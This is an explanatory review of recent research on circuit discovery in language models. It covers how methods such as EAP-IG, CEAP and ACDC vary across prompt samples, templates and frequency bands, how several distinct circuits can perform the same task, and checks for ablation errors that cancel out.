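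**logit difference = 3 × (a + b − ab)**

The gradient with respect to a is 3 × (1 − b), which is 0 while B is active, so neuron A has an attribution score of 0. Its own curvature is also 0, so the corrected score is 0 too. Actually patching A alone also has no effect. The same holds for B. Yet patching both neurons lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0, entirely because of the term −3ab.

No cut-off on these scores can pick out the pair, because any rule that admits a score of 0 also admits every neuron that does nothing. Testing every pair would find it, but even the smallest model in Li and Subramani has about 26 billion pairs of neurons. Averaging the gradient along a path, as EAP-IG does, can find the pair with less computation. If both activations rise evenly from 0 to 1, the gradient with respect to a averages 1.5, so A and B score 1.5 each.

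Some methods remove parts one at a time and measure the effect after each removal, instead of ranking the parts. If neurons A and B can each replace the other, a method that tests A first removes it, because nothing changes, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A. If a behaviour depends on ten such pairs, there are 1,024 equally good circuits of ten neurons. Two of them chosen at random share five neurons on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about one third. A low overlap between two runs can therefore come from redundancy in the model, without an error in either run.

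### New examples of the same task

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured how much a circuit changes with the sample of examples. They built on work by Méloux and colleagues, who had found that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits when given a new sample from the same source. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 from a set of about 10,000 examples and found a circuit from each, which gave six pairs to compare at every circuit size. They selected edges in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, IOI and completing a span of years with a later year.

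They attribute part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula, which multiplies a part's total change in activation by its average gradient. This gives every step of the path equal weight, even if the activation changes only during some of them. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the products. The difference can be shown with two invented parts that contribute separately to the output over a path of two steps.

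| | Change in activation, steps 1 and 2 | Gradient, steps 1 and 2 | EAP-IG | CEAP | Real patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part X | 1.0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Part Y | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

X has the larger true effect, but EAP-IG ranks Y above it because the zero gradient in the second step lowers X's average. If the cut-off admits only one part, EAP-IG wrongly selects Y. Wu and colleagues prove that the underlying CEAP score ranks parts by their true effects whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. A whole transformer isn't such a sum, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there. In their experiments, the circuits CEAP found on different subsets overlapped with each other at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and sometimes more. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by selecting irrelevant edges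 that happen to recur.

### New wordings of the same task

Méloux and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the prompts can greatly change an EAP-IG circuit. To find out why, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that expressed one task in several sentence templates and built a circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates for the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

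When researchers average scores over several templates, the mix of templates affects which neurons enter the circuit. A neuron that scores 1.0 in one template and 0 in another averages 0.8 if four-fifths of the prompts use the first template, but 0.2 if only one-fifth do. With a minimum score of 0.5, it belongs to the circuit only in the first case.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also warn that altering a circuit may have unexpected effects on unfamiliar wordings. In a single example, they used a circuit from one sentence to try to make the model favour a plural verb in another, but the model favoured the singular. The rest of their evidence on templates concerns which edges score highly, and two sets of edges with little overlap could still carry out the same computation.

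### Eleven thresholds and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five words, a target word, ten filler words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. All words in a prompt have a similar frequency in the model's training data, so the researchers could vary this frequency without changing the task. They used four frequency bands and a control that mixed words from all four, and drew three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. With five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

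They selected edges with ACDC, an older method that starts from the whole model and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A lower threshold leaves more edges in the circuit.

Since nobody knows the correct circuit for this task, Bayat Makou and colleagues had to choose the threshold by its results. They tried 11 values from 0.01 to 0.000001, each about 40 per cent of the one before, on one set of control prompts. They dropped a threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence from the full model. From the rest, they kept those whose circuits retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5 and fell within an expected range of sizes. A person then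 chose one threshold per model.

| Pythia model | Threshold | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy retained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.00158 | 436 | 32.9% | 85.0% | 0.24 |
| 160M | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 96.3% | 0.28 |
| 410M | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 96.8% | 0.29 |
| 1B | 0.00158 | 939 | 9.4% | 94.1% | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 94.1% | 0.499 |

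The circuits of the two largest models fall just under the KL limit. A limit of 0.4 would have excluded both and required lower thresholds, which give larger circuits. Moving the threshold up or down by one value changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The percentages in the table therefore partly reflect the filters and the final choice, and don't measure how much circuitry copying needs. But each model's threshold was the same for all bands, so it can't explain differences between a model's bands.

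### Different edges, similar behaviour

A new set of prompts from the same band changes the circuit considerably, and in larger models more than in the smallest.

| Pythia model | Mean overlap, same band | Mean overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

At an overlap of 0.385, two circuits of equal size share 56 per cent of their edges. Changing the band as well as the prompts lowers the overlap by at most 0.032. Researchers who drew only one set of prompts per band would find an overlap of about 0.37 between bands in the largest model and might conclude that rare and common words use different mechanisms. However, most of this difference also appears between circuits found with different prompts from the same band.

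The changes in edges have little effect on performance within a band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another set of prompts from the same band, its average accuracy was between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of its accuracy on the set used to find it, depending on the model.

The unstable edges tend to lie near the cut-off. For each model, the researchers compared edges that appeared in only one condition with those that appeared in all five, ranking both by EAP-IG score. In a circuit of 1,000 edges, the cut-off is at rank 1,000. The typical single-condition edge ranked 1.1 to 3.3 times as far down as the cut-off, depending on the model, while the typical edge from all five conditions ranked 0.39 to 0.50 times as far down. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the single-condition edges appeared in only one of the three draws. Of the edges common to all conditions, 57 to 82 per cent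 appeared in every draw.

Keeping only the most stable edges is still a poor rule. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recover 14 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy. Relaxing the requirement to three of the five conditions recovers at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model but the smallest. The consensus threshold in Li and Subramani similarly excludes parts that matter on some examples but not on all. In the five-condition comparison, the excluded edges seem to be replaceable, so no single one appears in every condition.

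To look for specialised edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found only in one band's circuit to the edges found in all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In the smallest model, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points. But in all five models, the gain on the band itself equals, to two decimals, the difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. The paper also reports that single-band edges add almost nothing once the edges from three or more conditions are present. Both results can be true if single-band edges and the edges from three or more conditions can replace each other. The gain would also equal that difference if the test had added every edge in the band's circuit outside the common ones, but the test would then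 show only that whole circuits work on other bands.

Whole circuits mostly work on other frequency bands, but less well in the largest model. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1 per cent of prompts with more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 71.7 per cent of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words have more edges.

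A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on a circuit's own band also remains in the test with added edges. It disappears under zero ablation, but the larger models fail almost completely there, so any advantage would be hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the three biggest models show a larger advantage of about 5 to 7 points, though it is not statistically significant. These results rule out a large specialised part more firmly than a small one.

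### Checks on the copying result

A test that finds no difference in function is informative only if it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy from the prompt, and after the other, it must answer from a table memorised in training. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads to copy and MLP blocks to answer from the table. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and performed equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is nearly complete.

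The main result also held for another 75 circuits, found for subject–verb agreement. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions preserved nearly all of the accuracy. Only one of the five models showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, when circuits were tested on their own band.

In another test with the copying task, the researchers removed the ten filler words, which changed the template as well as the length of the prompt. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the two versions overlapped by 0.54. The circuit found with the longer prompts got 88.9 per cent of the shorter prompts right, compared with 82.7 per cent for the circuit found with the shorter prompts. A change of template can therefore produce a different circuit without requiring a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues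 found a much larger difference, with almost no overlap between the circuits for their two groups of templates. Testing each of those circuits on the other group's sentences would show whether this difference also affects function.

The discovery method matters more than the frequency band. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of 2 to 15 per cent, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges had 88 to 96 per cent. The two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.28 to 0.42 in these models. One reason may be that EAP-IG scores each edge on its own, so a top-ranked set can leave out a link that connects the others.

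Neuron circuits avoid this problem, because keeping a neuron keeps all of its outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the effect of such a rule by keeping the edges common to all conditions, along with every other outgoing edge of the components involved. This raised accuracy by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. Repeated runs might therefore agree more closely on neurons than on edges, but a neuron circuit can also look more complete than the connections that the method identified. The researchers did not repeat their runs with neurons.

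For edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on fresh data, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. They suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 points. Repeating ACDC takes a lot of GPU time (about 736 hours for the 75 copying circuits), while repeating attribution patching takes far less.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

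Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked how different two good circuits can be, rather than how much circuits typically differ between repeated runs. Their method learns an on–off switch for every edge and favours sets of edges that are small, perform the task with all other edges set to zero, and destroy the behaviour when removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

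For IOI in GPT-2, the search found these two circuits.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the circuit removed | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent. They then found 20 good circuits for the task, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of only three edges, and when they excluded any one of these, the search still found another good circuit.

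They conclude that a model has many valid circuits for a task, so nobody should call one of them the mechanism. The accuracies after removal make this harder to interpret. If A and B were independent routes, like the two neurons that can replace each other, removing A should leave B working. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to about the level of guessing between two names. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits. Or B may perform the task only when the rest of the model is switched off. In that case, B can do IOI, but the intact model does not necessarily rely on it.

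### When the errors of an ablation cancel

A circuit can also pass a sufficiency test when the neurons outside it strongly affect the answer, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose a circuit contributes 3.0 to the logit difference. Outside it, four neurons add 1.0 each and four others subtract 1.0 each, so the full model also has a logit difference of 3.0. Ablating all eight leaves the difference at 3.0, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of exactly 1. But ablating only the four that add to the difference lowers it to −1.0, and ablating only the four that subtract from it raises it to 7.0.

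This objection applies especially to very small circuits, because nearly all of the model lies outside them. A search over many possible circuits can also favour those in which the errors happen to cancel. The three-edge circuit should be checked for this, since Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct when the right name is more probable than the wrong one, whatever else changes in the output. But cancellation can hardly be the whole explanation, because the three edges must carry information about the names to choose the right one on varied prompts.

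Researchers can look for cancelling errors by ablating random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit and measuring how much the results vary. If each of the eight outside neurons in the example has an even chance of being ablated, the logit difference still averages 3.0 over many trials, but its standard deviation is about 1.4. If the outside neurons had no effect, every trial would give 3.0. Moving all outside activations only part of the way to their replacement values wouldn't reveal the cancellation in this example, because the helpful and harmful effects would shrink together. It could reveal cancellation in a real model, whose response isn't linear.

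Another check is whether a circuit stays faithful as edges are added. Wu and colleagues describe a sentence for which a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, meaning that its faithfulness was 0.267 away from 1. With more edges, the unfaithfulness rose to around 80. They propose giving each circuit the worst value found at its own size or any larger size, so that a low value doesn't count if larger circuits do worse. The figure of 80 exaggerates the failure, though. Unfaithfulness is the absolute gap between circuit and model divided by the size of the full model's response, and in their data the extreme values come mostly from sentences where that response is close to zero. The absolute gap tended to be smaller on those sentences.

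Another option is to change the model. Wu and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero and found that the circuits for tasks became smaller. With fewer connections, fewer parts outside the circuit can influence the answer, so errors should be less likely to cancel. Pruning still selects circuits that pass the test, so small circuits from these models need the same check with random ablations.

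Sparse training doesn't seem to make a circuit independent of the wording either. Wu and colleagues tested the sparse models on two coding tasks, including one on matching single and double quotation marks. The models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose as more weights became zero, but the overlap between different tasks rose to a comparable level. The models may have merged their circuits for one task, or they may have fewer parts available and use each for more purposes.

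In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned faithfulness and minimality into statistical tests of whether a set of parts counts as a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work for the finding that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. They also compare each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit does better than all 100. If a circuit were just another random set, this would happen about 1 per cent of the time. But the random edges don't have to connect, so most of these sets probably can't carry information from the input to the output. Random sets that form connected paths would be a harder test.
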